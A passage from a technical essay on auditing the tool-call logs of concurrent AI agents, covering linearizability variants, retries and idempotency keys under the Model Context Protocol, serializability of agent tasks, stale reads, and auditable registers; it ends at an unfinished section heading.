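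Another repair is to drop the requirement that operations go one at a time. Castañeda, Rajsbaum and Raynal (2015), in *Specifying Concurrent Problems*, credit Neiger with the first such definition, set-linearizability. Here a linearization is a sequence of sets, and all the operations in a set happen together. The specification takes a state *q* and a set of invocations, and gives the next state and a set of responses:

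δ(*q*, *Inv*) = (*q*′, *Res*).

If every set has one member, this is an ordinary sequential specification, as *Algoritmo Concurrente por Conjuntos de Pilas con Multiplicidad* (2023) points out.

Neiger considered operations that write a value and return everything written so far. For example, two agents might each post a plan to a shared board and get back all the plans on it. If their calls overlap, each agent may receive both plans. In any one-at-a-time order, the first agent would have received a plan that nobody had posted yet. Putting both calls in one set avoids this contradiction. A looser sequential specification could also allow these replies, but Castañeda and colleagues object that the linearization points would then lose their meaning, because the first operation would seem to return a value that the second had not yet written.

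Set-linearizability is enough for the booking tool if C learns everything in one call. Suppose an `overview` call returns "40 left, no bookings". A's `book` and C's `overview` can share a set, and the specification can allow that reply when they do. Set-linearizability isn't enough if C makes two separate calls, `read` and then `list_bookings`. Because `read` comes first, the two calls belong in different sets, and `book` can join only one of them. If `book` joins `read`, the later list should contain the booking, and if it joins `list_bookings`, the earlier read should have returned 100.

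Castañeda and colleagues found the same obstacle in their own example, where one operation is affected by two others that don't overlap. Their solution, interval-linearizability, lets an operation extend over several consecutive sets. A's call then covers both of C's:

| Step | Operations that begin | Operations that end | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `book`, `read` | `read`: 40 | 40 left, no booking, `book` unfinished |
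| 2 | `list_bookings` | `list_bookings`: none; `book`: ok | 40 left, one booking |

They prove that each tool can still pass or fail on its own under this definition, which is the property that makes linearizability practical for several tools. But the specification is longer than an ordinary one, because it must describe each operation and also define what every operation can see in the middle of the others. Only the tool's developers are likely to know that. An auditor who infers it from the log could excuse a fault by listing it as a permitted intermediate state.

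The early "ok" is still wrong under either definition, because an operation's sets must come before those of any operation that starts after its response. C would therefore still have to read 40.

### A retry that takes effect twice

The third history involves a smaller reservation and a slow network.

1. A's harness sends `reserve(30)` at 0, and the network delays it.
2. The harness gives up at 5 and sends the request again.
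3. The first copy takes effect at 6 and the second at 7. A gets one "ok", at 8.
4. C calls `read` at 9 and gets 40 at 10.

If the log contains a single `reserve(30)` from 0 to 8, no order fits, because one reservation would leave 70. If it contains both attempts, with the first pending and the second running from 5 to 8, both can come before C's read, and the log passes. The tool correctly executed both requests from the harness. The assumption that one intended action produces one operation fails here, but linearizability never required it. Omitting retries from the log therefore makes the harness's mistake look like a fault in the tool.

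With both attempts in the log, the auditor can also show that both took effect, since C would otherwise have read 70. If the amount had been 60, the balance would have been only 40 when the second copy ran, and the call would have returned "refused". The agent would then have reported that it had no reservation when it did have one.

The usual fix is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness attaches to every attempt at the same action. The specification's state now includes a table of keys and replies. If the key in `reserve(n, key)` is new, the tool handles the request normally and stores its reply. If the key is already in the table, the tool returns the stored reply and changes nothing. C then reads 70 whichever copy arrives first.

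Badly chosen keys can cause errors. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and a time bucket. Two deliberate reservations of 30 in the same bucket would then share a key, and the tool would ignore the second. The tool would also treat a retry as new if the harness recomputed the key after the bucket had changed, or if a model reworded an email before sending it again. The harness can avoid these errors by saving a random key before its first attempt and reusing it for each retry. The tool must also remember keys for longer than any copy of the call can be delayed.

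### A crash before the reply

In the fourth history, A calls `reserve(60)` at time 0. The tool lowers the balance at 4, crashes at 5 before replying, and restarts at 8. C then reads 40 between 9 and 10.

The ordinary definition already covers this case, because the auditor can include A's pending call and put it before C's. If the crash had erased the change, C would have read 100 and the auditor could have left A's call out.

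The ordinary definition doesn't cover crashes, however, so it can't specify what a tool must preserve through one. Durable linearizability adds crashes to the history as events and requires the history to be linearizable once those events are removed (*Survey of Persistent Memory Correctness Conditions*, 2022). Completed operations must survive the crash, while interrupted ones may or may not. The tool would have broken this rule if it had sent A its "ok" at 4.5 and C had read 100 after the restart. In practice, an operation should count as having taken effect only when its result is in storage that survives a crash. *Flat-Combining-Based Persistent Data Structures for Non-Volatile Memory* (Rusanovsky et al., 2020) makes this point about its own design.

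*Efficient Lock-Free Durable Sets* (2019) treats an interrupted operation as finished when recovery ends, which sets a deadline for it to take effect. Suppose that after the restart C reads 100 and D later reads 40. The ordinary definition accepts the order C, A, D, because a pending call can take effect at any time. With the deadline, A's reservation must have taken effect by 8 or not at all, so the log fails the check. The deadline also makes the log easier to check, because an interrupted call no longer overlaps every later call. But the deadline is justified only if no copy of the request survives elsewhere, for example in a network queue that delivers it after the restart.

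Durability makes a tool slower, because the tool has to save each change before replying. Under a weaker condition, buffered durable linearizability, a crash may erase operations that had already completed. Tools can then save changes in batches, but an "ok" in the log no longer proves that the reservation survived the crash. The auditor also needs a record of when the tool crashed, which an opaque tool may not provide.

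A can't tell from any of these conditions whether to try again. To find out, A needs the tool to be detectable, which *Delay-Free Concurrency on Faulty Persistent Memory* (2018) defines as keeping operations and their return values in storage that survives the crash. A budget tool meets this condition if it saves each idempotency key and reply together with the new balance. A can then resend the request with the same key and get the original reply.

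### What the Model Context Protocol promises

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated July 28, 2026, can require a client to retry a request without making the retry safe. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must issue it again with a new request ID. The server therefore can't use the ID to recognise the second request as a copy of the first, so following the standard can produce the third history.

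The server might stop the first copy in time. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat a disconnection as a cancellation, but only recommends that it stop work. The protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets servers ignore a cancellation if the work is finished or can't be cancelled. Over HTTP, a server must not send anything further about a cancelled request, so its outcome will never reach the log. An auditor should therefore treat a cancelled call as pending and never assume that it didn't happen.

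Tasks help with long-running calls, but only once the client has the task ID. The server generates the ID, and the latest redesign removed the method for listing tasks, so a client that loses the reply containing the ID has no standard way to find the task. A client can request cancellation, and the server must acknowledge the request but may keep running the task. If the client then stops polling, the log never shows how the task ended.

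Sometimes the protocol turns one action into several requests. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the server to reply "input_required". The client then repeats the call with the answer and a new request ID. If the tool acts only once, the auditor can treat the exchange as one operation, from the first request to the final reply.

The protocol's label for idempotence is `idempotentHint`, one of four optional hints about a tool's behaviour. A tool without it counts as not idempotent. According to a blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must distrust such hints unless they trust the server, and many servers provide none. The hint that a tool is read-only needs the same caution, because an auditor who relies on it to leave unanswered calls out of a check could miss a real change.

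Even with a truthful `idempotentHint`, a call can still be unsafe to retry if another caller changes the state in between. The hint means only that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect, though the blog post interprets it as "Safe to retry on failure". Suppose A calls `set_limit(50)`, the request is delayed, and a retry succeeds. B then calls `set_limit(80)`. When the delayed request arrives, it sets the limit back to 50, overwriting B's change. The retry was unsafe even though the operation is idempotent and the history is linearizable. An idempotency key would have prevented this, because the tool would have recognised the delayed request as a duplicate.

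NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) warned that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that implementers may overlook it. The list of changes in the protocol's July version doesn't include a standard idempotency key, but tool developers can still accept one as an ordinary argument. The new version documents how to attach trace identifiers to requests. A harness could use these to link several attempts in the log, but they don't stop a duplicate from taking effect.

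### How often agents repeat an action

Mansoor and colleagues tested how much retries matter in a simulator with deliberately unreliable tools. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message in one task, and record an invoice in the other. At the highest fault level, requests timed out after dispatch with probability 0.35, and the other three faults had probabilities between 0.10 and 0.25. One group of agents had instructions to retry failed calls without checking whether the action had already succeeded. The other used a wrapper that made this check before retrying and attached idempotency keys. Each figure below is the share of 25 runs in which an agent repeated a side effect.

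| Task | Fault level | Retry without checking | Check before retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | high | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | high | 76% | 20% |

Four of the six differences are statistically significant at the 5% level; the exceptions are customer activation at low and medium fault levels. The absolute rates are weak evidence about deployed agents, because the researchers chose the fault probabilities and told the first group not to check.

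Auditors can learn more from comparing duplicates with task success. At the highest fault level, agents that retried without checking still completed 96% of the invoice tasks, but 76% of runs contained a duplicate. An auditor who checked only whether the invoice was recorded would miss most of these duplicates. With a log of every attempt, the auditor would know where to look for them.

Checking first does not remove the risk. In a separate comparison on the customer task, agents that checked but never retried duplicated actions in about 20% of runs, against 28% for those that checked and then retried, and 42% for those that retried without checking. Mansoor and colleagues warn that the check may itself read outdated state. Even an accurate check can fail, as this history shows:

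1. A's `reserve(30)` times out at 5, with the request still on its way.
2. The wrapper reads the balance between 6 and 7 and correctly gets 100.
3. The delayed request takes effect at 8.
4. The wrapper's retry takes effect at 9, leaving 40.

Every reply was correct when the tool gave it. The check and the retry are separate operations, and the original request took effect between them.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this kind of gap on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They ran 16 types of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or revoking a role, and forced another program to write at the worst moment. Reading the state first and then writing produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as writing with no check. When the database tested the safety conditions and wrote in one statement, none of the 3,520 trials produced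 an unsafe write. One condition was that the effect had not already happened. In the team's simulator, removing only that condition made 4.2% of decisions unsafe for models that always acted.

Without any guard, the simulator's figure was 41.7%. It was the same for four models of different sizes that almost never declined to act, so it probably reflects the mix of hazards in the test more than the models themselves. The comparison between guards is more useful because each guard was tested on the same proposals. It supports putting the duplicate check inside the tool, in the same step as the write. An agent's harness can't combine the check and the write this way unless the tool offers a conditional operation.

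## If every call has its instant, does the log explain the outcome?

Even if every call in a log has a valid linearization point, the agents' tasks can together produce a result that running them one at a time, in any order, could not. Linearizability applies to individual calls, but a task consists of many calls, and other agents can change the shared state during the model inference between them.

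### A canary built on a bad image

Lyu and colleagues recorded such a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty rollout had left three services, geo, profile and reservation, running the wrong software image. Agent A had to find every affected service and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release for geo, a trial copy that later takes a small share of live traffic. B was to read geo's current image and create geo-canary with the same image.

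| Time (seconds) | Agent | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| before 4.5 | A | list the services | three on the bad image, no canary |
| 4.5 | B | read geo's image | bad |
| 6.1 | B | create geo-canary | canary on the bad image |
| 8.2 | A | repair the three services | all three on the good image |

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. It wasn't running yet, so it raised no alarm, and the fault would have appeared only when the next release sent it live traffic. When Lyu and colleagues replayed the case with their own coordination system, A repaired geo at 15.7 seconds instead of 8.2, still after B had built the canary.

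Every call here passes a linearizability check, with the times in the table as linearization points. A's list correctly omits a canary that doesn't exist yet, B's read returns the image geo has at 4.5, and each write does what the agent asked. The auditor has a complete and correct order of the calls but can't tell from the check that anything went wrong.

The agents also never wrote to the same object, since A changed existing services and B created a new one. So the common precaution of giving each agent its own resources to change would not have prevented the fault.

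### Putting whole tasks in order

A run is serializable if it is equivalent to running the tasks one at a time, each from start to finish, in some order. Lyu and colleagues require that each read return what it would have returned in that order, and that every object end in the state that order would have left. Two tasks have only two serial orders, so we can compare the run with both.

| | A's first list | B's reading of geo | Canary at the end |
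|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | no canary | good | good |
| B, then A | canary on the bad image | bad | good, because A repairs it too |
| What happened | no canary | bad | bad |

Neither order fits, so the run is not serializable.

With many tasks there are too many orders to compare one by one. Database designers use a precedence graph instead, with one node per task and an arrow from X to Y in any of three cases:

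- Y read a value that X wrote.
- Y overwrote a value that X wrote.
- Y overwrote a value that X had read.

Each arrow means that X has to come before Y in the serial order. If the graph has no cycle, the run is serializable. A cycle doesn't always rule out a serial order, so for the canary the comparison above is the real proof. But the graph shows where the trouble came from:

- A → B, because A listed the services and B then added one.
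- B → A, because B read geo's image and A then overwrote it.

The first arrow is easy to miss. The canary didn't exist when A listed the services, so if the log records only the services that the call returned, nothing connects A's call to the canary. Database engineers call this a phantom read. To catch it, the log has to record the list itself as something that A read and B changed.

The cycle also passes through two objects. Geo's history alone is consistent with B's task coming first, and the list's history alone is consistent with A's task coming first. An auditor can check linearizability one tool at a time, but checking serializability requires the calls on all the tools together and a record of which task each call belonged to.

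Strict serializability also requires the serial order to respect real time, so a task that finished before another began must come before it. If every task made just one call, strict serializability would be the same as linearizability. The real-time condition matters in the following invented run, where agent D is writing a status report.

1. D reads geo's image, which is bad.
2. A repairs geo and finishes its task.
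3. E starts a new task, switches off an alert and finishes.
4. D reads the alert, which is off.

Every reply is consistent with the order E, D, A, so the run is serializable. It isn't strictly serializable, because A finished before E began. D reports a bad image and a silent alert, but the cluster was never in that state. An auditor who accepted the order E, D, A would also put A's and E's tasks the wrong way round.

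### Does linearizability assume short calls?

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's work as long operations with three phases. The agent reads some shared items, the model generates a response, and the agent writes the result in one indivisible step. The paper defines several anomalies for such operations, and the main one is stale generation. It occurs when agent *i* reads an item, another agent *j* changes it, and *i* then writes a result based on the old value:

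read time of *i* < write time of *j* < write time of *i*,

where the value *i* read differs from the value *j* wrote.

Applying this to the canary shows that A was the agent with stale information. B read geo's image at 4.5, and geo still had that image when B created the canary at 6.1, so B's information was current. A made its repairs at 8.2 from a list that had been out of date since 6.1.

Khan argues that linearizability doesn't carry over directly to agents because it assumes operations of bounded length. But Herlihy and Wing's definition sets no such limit, so an operation's invocation and response can be an hour apart. Khan's objection applies better to mechanisms that lock data, or keep a snapshot of it, for as long as an operation runs. These become inefficient when the operation includes minutes of inference.

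The difficulty for an auditor is that B's thinking time falls between tool calls. If each call is an operation, the 1.6 seconds between B's read and its write belong to no operation, so linearizability doesn't restrict what other agents do in that time.

We could instead join each agent's calls into one long operation. B's operation would be "create a canary with geo's current image", and A's would be "repair every service on the bad image". The log then fails the ordinary definition, because no pair of instants fits the outcome, however long the operations are allowed to take. If A's operation took effect first, the canary should have the good image. If B's took effect first, A should have repaired the canary.

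Joining calls into longer operations makes the operations overlap more, so their timing rules out fewer possible orders and it is harder to find one that fits. Someone also has to specify the correct result of the whole operation. That was possible here because each task had one right result, but it would be much harder for a task such as summarising an incident.

### Lost updates and reordered effects

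Khan also reproduced failures in released agent software. LangGraph, a widely used framework, keeps shared state in named channels, and by default a new value in a channel replaces the old one. Users of deer-flow, a ByteDance application built on LangGraph, reported that its to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. According to the project's regression test, a later step sent an empty value for the list, which erased its items. Khan reproduced the loss, then applied the project's own rule for merging values, and the items survived.

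This bug is weak evidence about concurrency. The step that erased the list came after the one that filled it, so the list could be lost without any calls overlapping. A plain list of the two writes in order explains the loss completely. Khan classifies the bug as a lost update and doesn't claim that it meets the timing condition for stale generation.

Khan's test of Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory, is better evidence. In each of six rounds, four agents had to read a shared plan and append their next step. Later writes replaced earlier ones, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. In any serial order, each agent would have started from the block the previous one left, and all four additions would have survived.

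Tool calls that a model issues together in one reply can also take effect in the wrong order. LangGraph's standard component for running them, ToolNode, starts them all at once, so they take effect in the order they finish. Khan gave models a task with five steps that had to happen in sequence, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. GPT-4o mini issued several calls together in all 30 trials, and the effects were out of order in 22. Llama 3.2 did so in 3 of 30 trials, and the effects were out of order in 2. Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call at a time, and the effects were never out of order.

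Khan used the real ToolNode and real model output but simulated the tools and their delays, so the rates don't estimate how often deployed systems fail this way. When Khan ran the calls one at a time, all 33 batches took effect in the right order.

A linearizability check wouldn't report this failure, provided the tools' replies fit the order in which they ran. The calls in a batch overlap, and linearizability doesn't require overlapping calls to take effect in the order the model intended. The transcript wouldn't reveal the failure either, because ToolNode returned the results in the order of the requests in all 33 batches. An auditor who took that for the order of execution would often have been wrong.

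### Are coordination failures really concurrency failures?

*Position* (ICML 2026) argues that many failures blamed on poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures. It limits this claim to agents that share changeable state while their models think. Its main reason is that inference is much slower than tool calls, which gives other agents plenty of time to invalidate what an agent has read.

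In one of its examples, coding agent A reads `utils.py` and writes a program that uses the file's function `f_A`. Meanwhile, coding agent B renames the function to `func_A`, so A's program no longer runs.

Whether this is a concurrency failure depends on B's instructions. If B only had to rename the function, running A's task and then B's would break the program in the same way. The run is then serializable, and the fault lies in the task definitions. If B also had to update every use of the function, either serial order would have worked. The program broke because B looked for uses before A had written one, and A read the file before B changed it, which gives two opposite arrows, as in the canary case. An auditor therefore needs each agent's instructions as well as its calls.

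The statistics support the position less clearly than the examples do. *Position* cites MAST, a study of failures in multi-agent systems, as finding that 36.9% of failures involve misalignment between agents, and attributes these failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. But Khan ran a detector for stale generation on MAST's public data and found no cases in the 600 runs it could parse, which puts the rate for such runs below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Few of those runs had agents reading and then writing shared state.

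The two findings don't quite contradict each other. Khan could parse only 600 of 1,242 runs, and the detector checked for one pattern of reads and writes made through tools. It could miss cases like another example in *Position*, where an agent starts carrying out a plan before a correction arrives. Still, the 36.9% is at most the share of failures in which concurrency might have played a part.

Comparing agents with and without isolation gives more direct evidence. *Position* reports that a coding system called CAID scored 63.3% when each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and the system checked the results as it merged them. Agents sharing one workspace scored 55.5%, slightly worse than a single agent at 57.2%.

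Khan's other measurements suggest that how often stale generation occurs depends largely on the system's design. The first three rows below come from workloads Khan built, and the last two from scenarios modelled on agent frameworks' published examples. All used GPT-4o.

| Workload | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|
| One agent plans, then another executes | 1 of 100 |
| Three agents handle a support ticket | 35 of 100 |
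| An editor and a reviewer work on one document | 100 of 100 |
| Agents share a workspace | 90 of 100 |
| Five scenarios without shared state | 0 of 500 |

Khan designed the first workload to suppress the anomaly and the third to guarantee it, so the 1% and the 100% mainly confirm that the detector works. The 35% is more informative, but it describes only one arrangement of three agents. None of these figures estimates how common the problem is in deployed systems.

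### Stale reads that do no harm

An agent can act on old information and still do the right thing. Zheng and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of changes. In one pair, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Another program then either adds an audit entry, which leaves the snapshot eligible, or marks the validation as failed. Both changes raise the snapshot's version from 17 to 18, so the version number alone can't show which change matters.

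The PostgreSQL experiment compared three checks that a database can make in the same step as the write. The middle column covers the 1,600 trials per check in which the change was harmless. The last column covers all 3,520 trials, including those in which going ahead would have been unsafe.

| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
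| nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| this record's version is unchanged | 80% | 38.1% |
| the conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three checks let an unsafe write through in these trials. But the 80% doesn't mean most stale reads are harmless in practice. The researchers chose the mix of changes, and the version check blocked the harmless ones that raised the record's version.

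The third check can detect only the hazards its list of conditions covers. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the list didn't cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the check missed all five. An auditor who wants to dismiss a stale read as harmless has the same problem, because they need to know everything the action depended on.

Khan gave an agent the same context again, with only the stale value replaced by the fresh one, and checked whether its decision changed.

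| Agent's role | Stale reads that changed the decision |
|---|---|
| Reviewer assessing a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer resolving a ticket | 18 of 33 |
| Editor writing new text | 0 of 100 |

In the workload where every session had a stale generation, only 43 of the 143 cases affected a decision. In all of these cases, the agent had read an item before anyone had written it. Khan tested outdated values separately in a controlled task, where replacing the old value with the new one changed a ticket's priority in 150 of 200 trials. A language model judged whether the engineer's and editor's written decisions had changed. A person checked a sample of 60 of these judgements and agreed with 59.

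This test also makes up for an assumption in Khan's theory that a model's input fully determines its output, which is usually false because most deployed models sample their outputs. An auditor can detect a stale read without this assumption, because the definition uses only recorded values and times. The assumption matters only for the further claim that the agent would have decided differently with the fresh value. To check that claim for a model that samples, an auditor would have to rerun the decision many times with each value and compare how often each result occurs.

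Serializability can be too strict in the same way. In one replay of the canary case, B began by listing every service, so all three of A's repairs changed something B had read, but only geo's image mattered to B's plan. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. If A had repaired the canary, the cluster would have ended in the right state, even though the precedence graph would still have had a cycle. Lyu and colleagues write that no stronger model would have acted differently, but a more careful one might have repaired the canary after the closing check.

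### What the log has to record

To explain why B built a canary on a bad image, the log has to record which version of each object an agent read, and when. Kubernetes already gives its objects version numbers. Here is the canary log with invented version numbers added.

| Time (seconds) | Task | Call | Versions read | Versions written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before 4.5 | A | list the services | list 1, geo 1 | |
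| 4.5 | B | read geo's image | geo 1 | |
| 6.1 | B | create geo-canary | | list 2, canary 1 |
| 8.2 | A | repair geo | | geo 2 |

A program could now draw the precedence graph. A read version 1 of the list and B wrote version 2, so A comes before B. B read version 1 of geo and A wrote version 2, so B comes before A. The auditor can also trace the canary's bad image back to version 1 of geo.

The times help to assign responsibility. Version 1 of geo was still current when B created the canary, so checking again just before the write would have made no difference. If A had repaired geo at 5 seconds, B's value would have been outdated, and a second check would have revealed the change.

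The software that runs the agents should record these versions, because models don't always report them correctly. When Zheng and colleagues asked models which version they had seen, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals. A check that used this model's numbers allowed unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions, but allowed none when it used the numbers the software had recorded.

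Recording every read is difficult in practice. S-Bus, an earlier system by Khan, uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they have read. According to Lyu and colleagues, 74% of the reads in one coding workload never appeared in that traffic.

Plans that pass from one agent to another need an additional record. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes a planner that writes a shipping plan based on version 3 of a customer's requirement. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the order. Everything the second agent read was up to date, so a log of its own reads would look faultless, even though the plan it followed was based on the planner's outdated read.

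In 30 live runs with a change of this kind, an agent that checked only whether it had the latest versions acted on the outdated plan every time. Chen and colleagues then tested S-Bus's conflict check on such handovers. It detected none of 30 conflicts on its own, and all 30 once it also received the versions each plan was based on. A stored plan should therefore link to the exact versions its author worked from. The application can add these links without asking the model, because it knows which records it put in the model's context.

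Such links show what information a model had, but not which of it affected the decision. If several inputs were out of date, and the log kept the full context and the model's settings, the auditor can rerun the decision as Khan did, replacing one stale input at a time with a fresh value. If the fresh value changes the decision in most reruns, the stale input probably explains what the agent did. If it rarely does, the auditor has to look for another cause.

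## Can acting and recording be made one step?

Even when a tool writes its own log, acting and recording are usually separate steps. Suppose the budget tool, starting from 100, runs like this:

1. A's `reserve(60)` succeeds and leaves 40.
2. B's `reserve(60)` fails for lack of money.
3. The tool logs "B: refused".
4. The tool logs "A: ok".

The tool is linearizable, because the order A, B explains both replies. But an auditor who takes the log's order as the order of effects will conclude that the tool refused B while the budget was full. The replies reveal this mistake, but if A and B had each reserved 30, both would have received "ok", and nothing in the log would show that the entries were in the wrong order.

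A crash between steps 1 and 4 is worse, because the money is gone and the log has no record of it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents' tool calls that has this kind of gap, because it returns its decision before writing the audit record.

Logging first causes the opposite error. If the tool logs A's reservation and crashes before lowering the balance, the log contains a reservation that never happened. The log's order can also be wrong, since A's call may stall after writing its entry while B's call writes its own entry and takes the money. An entry written in advance also can't include the tool's reply, and most of an auditor's inferences depend on that reply.

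If a tool logs each action before taking it, no action goes unrecorded. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a design for agents' sessions in which a hook saves each entry before the action takes effect. A tool can also write one entry before the effect and another after it, as a harness does around a call, but those entries don't determine the order in which overlapping calls took effect.

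An auditor can look for missing and false entries by comparing the log with the state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) requires every change between the start and end of a run to match a successful entry, and every successful entry to match a change. The test counts operations by type and target but ignores their order, so it would accept the two reservations of 30 in either order.

Entries can also disappear while the software is writing them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured this loss when several programs wrote to one audit ledger at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the records vanished without an error message, and with eight, 31.32% did. Sending all entries through a single writer should prevent this loss, but that writer records them in the order they arrive.

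### An audit with its own place in the order

Researchers have studied the gap between acting and recording mainly for reads of a register, which holds a single value. *Auditable Register Emulations* (Cogo and Bessani, 2019) added an `audit` operation that reports who has read which values. *The Synchronization Power of Auditable Registers* (Attiya, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2023) defined audits in terms of linearizability. Under this definition, reads, writes and audits must all fit into one order, and an audit must report exactly the reads that come before it in that order.

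This can require an audit to report a read that hasn't finished. Suppose the register holds 1.

1. C starts a read, fetches 1 from memory and stalls.
2. The owner writes 2 and finishes.
3. An auditor runs an audit from start to finish.
4. C's read returns 1.

C's read must come before the write, and the write precedes the audit, so the audit must report C. The 2023 paper calls this an atomic audit. It also defines a weaker regular audit, which must report every read that finished before the audit began but may omit reads that overlap the audit.

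If C never reaches step 4, its read stays pending. The ordinary definition then lets us drop the read from the order, so the audit need not report it, although C has already learned the value. Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity*, close this loophole with the idea of an effective operation, whose caller can already determine its result. Formally, an operation *op* by process *p* is *v*-effective after a partial run α if

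for every partial run β that *p* can't distinguish from α, *op* returns *v* in every continuation of β in which it completes.

The 2025 paper also describes how a reader could exploit a careless design. Suppose one memory word holds both the value and the list of its readers. To read, a process fetches the word, adds its own name to the list, and writes the word back with a compare-and-set. A process can stop after the fetch, appearing to have crashed, without breaking any rule. It then knows the value but has changed nothing in memory, so no audit can detect the read.

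An agent's harness can create the same gap if it passes a document to the model before logging the reply. If the harness crashes in between, the model has received the document, but the log contains at most an unanswered read. Unanswered reads don't affect a linearizability check, but an auditor investigating a leak shouldn't ignore them.

### Reading and marking in one instruction

Attiya and colleagues remove the gap by using an instruction called fetch-and-xor, which returns the contents of a memory word and flips chosen bits in it in one indivisible step. Their register keeps a sequence number, the current value and one bit per reader in a word *R*. Its three operations work as follows:

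- To read, a process applies fetch-and-xor to *R*, which returns the value and flips the process's own bit.
- To write, a process copies the old value and its list of readers to an archive. It then uses compare-and-set to replace the contents of *R*. If another process has read the value since the copy, the compare-and-set fails, and the writer copies the list again.
- To audit, a process reads *R* and then the archive.

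Readers shouldn't be able to tell from the bits who else has read the value. So the writer starts each new value with a random pattern of bits that only writers and auditors know. Here is an example with the pattern 101.

| Event | Bits for A, B and C | Bits after the auditor removes the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The writer stores a new value | 101 | 000: no readers |
| B reads | 111 | 010: B |
| A reads | 011 | 110: A and B |

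When A reads, it receives the previous bits, 111. It can't tell from these whether B has read the value, because the random pattern could have been 111.

A reader that flipped its bit twice would erase its own mark. To prevent this, a second register holds the latest sequence number, and each reader checks it first. If the number hasn't changed since its last read, the reader returns the value it already has without changing *R*. Each reader can therefore cause at most one failed attempt per write, so with *m* readers a write needs at most *m* + 1 attempts.

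A read that uses *R* has its linearization point at its fetch-and-xor, a write that changes *R* at its successful compare-and-set, and an audit at its reading of *R*. Because the two registers can't change at the same instant, a repeat read may return the old value just after a write has changed *R*. The proof then places the read immediately before that write. The proof shows that a read belongs in the order if and only if it is effective. Any audit that starts after a read has become effective will report that read, even if the reader has stopped.

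The guarantee covers readers that follow the algorithm but may stop early. The audit also returns an unordered set, which shows that A and B both read the value but not who read it first or how often.

The paper extends the method to counters and other objects with version numbers, as long as their updates return nothing. The budget tool's `reserve` does return a reply, so it needs a different construction. One possibility is to store the balance inside the log:

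```
reserve(n):
1   old := newest
2   if n > old.balance: entry := (caller, n, "refused", old.balance, old)
3   else: entry := (caller, n, "ok", old.balance - n, old)
4   if CAS(newest, old, entry): return entry.reply
5   go to line 1
```

Here `newest` points to the latest log entry. Each entry contains the caller, the request, the reply, the resulting balance and a link to the previous entry. The successful compare-and-set at line 4 changes the balance and adds the entry in one step, and it is the linearization point for both grants and refusals. The entries are therefore in the same order as the effects, and B's refusal can't appear before the reservation that caused it. If the code runs on a server that sends agents only the reply, an agent can't learn the result of its request until the entry exists.

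A database can do the same by changing the balance and inserting the log entry in one transaction. But refusals, which used to change nothing, now compete with other calls to add an entry, and reads would have to as well. The method also requires the effect and the record to be in the same store. An email server is outside the database, so sending a message and logging it can't be one step, and the operator still has to choose which comes first.

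### The cost of an exact audit

Atomic audits are harder to build than ordinary reads and writes because they can solve consensus. In this problem, several processes each propose a value and must all decide on the same one, and each must finish even if the others crash. Two processes can't do this with ordinary registers. Attiya and colleagues showed that they can if each has a register that it can audit:

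1. Write your proposal in your own register, which starts empty.
2. Read the other process's register.
3. Audit your own register to learn what the other process read there.
4. Decide according to the following table.

| What you find | Your decision |
|---|---|
| The other register was empty | your own proposal |
| You saw the other proposal, but the other process had found your register empty | the other proposal |
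| You saw the other proposal, and the other process hadn't found your register empty | the larger proposal |

With ordinary registers, a process can't distinguish the last two cases, because it doesn't know whether the other process saw its proposal. The audit provides this information, but it must be exact. A regular audit could miss a read that had found the register empty but had not yet finished. One process might then choose the larger proposal while the other chose its own.

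The consensus number of an object is the largest number of processes that can solve consensus using such objects and ordinary registers. An ordinary register has consensus number 1. For an auditable register with one writer and atomic audits, the number is 2 if there is only one reader or only one auditor, and at least *n* if *n* processes can both read and audit. Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues proved in *Auditable Shared Objects* (2025) that the number is exactly *m* + *n* with *n* writers and *m* readers.

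Therefore, no algorithm can build an atomic audit from plain reads and writes. This is a modest problem on a single computer, since processors offer stronger instructions such as compare-and-set, but it matters more when several servers hold copies of the data. The ABD register can survive server crashes without its servers solving consensus. If it also offered atomic audits, it could be used to solve consensus, which no deterministic protocol can guarantee when messages may take arbitrarily long and even one server may crash. A replicated tool with exact audits must therefore rely on some assumption about timing or accept that it may sometimes stall.

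A regular audit needs only plain reads and writes. In the version by Attiya and colleagues, each reader fetches the value, adds it to its own log and then returns. The auditor collects all the logs, much as an investigator might collect records from several agents' harnesses. If the agents have already stopped, this is usually enough, because the audit must report every read that finished before it began. The audit can still miss a reader that fetched the value but stopped before logging it.

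### What tamper-evident logs prove

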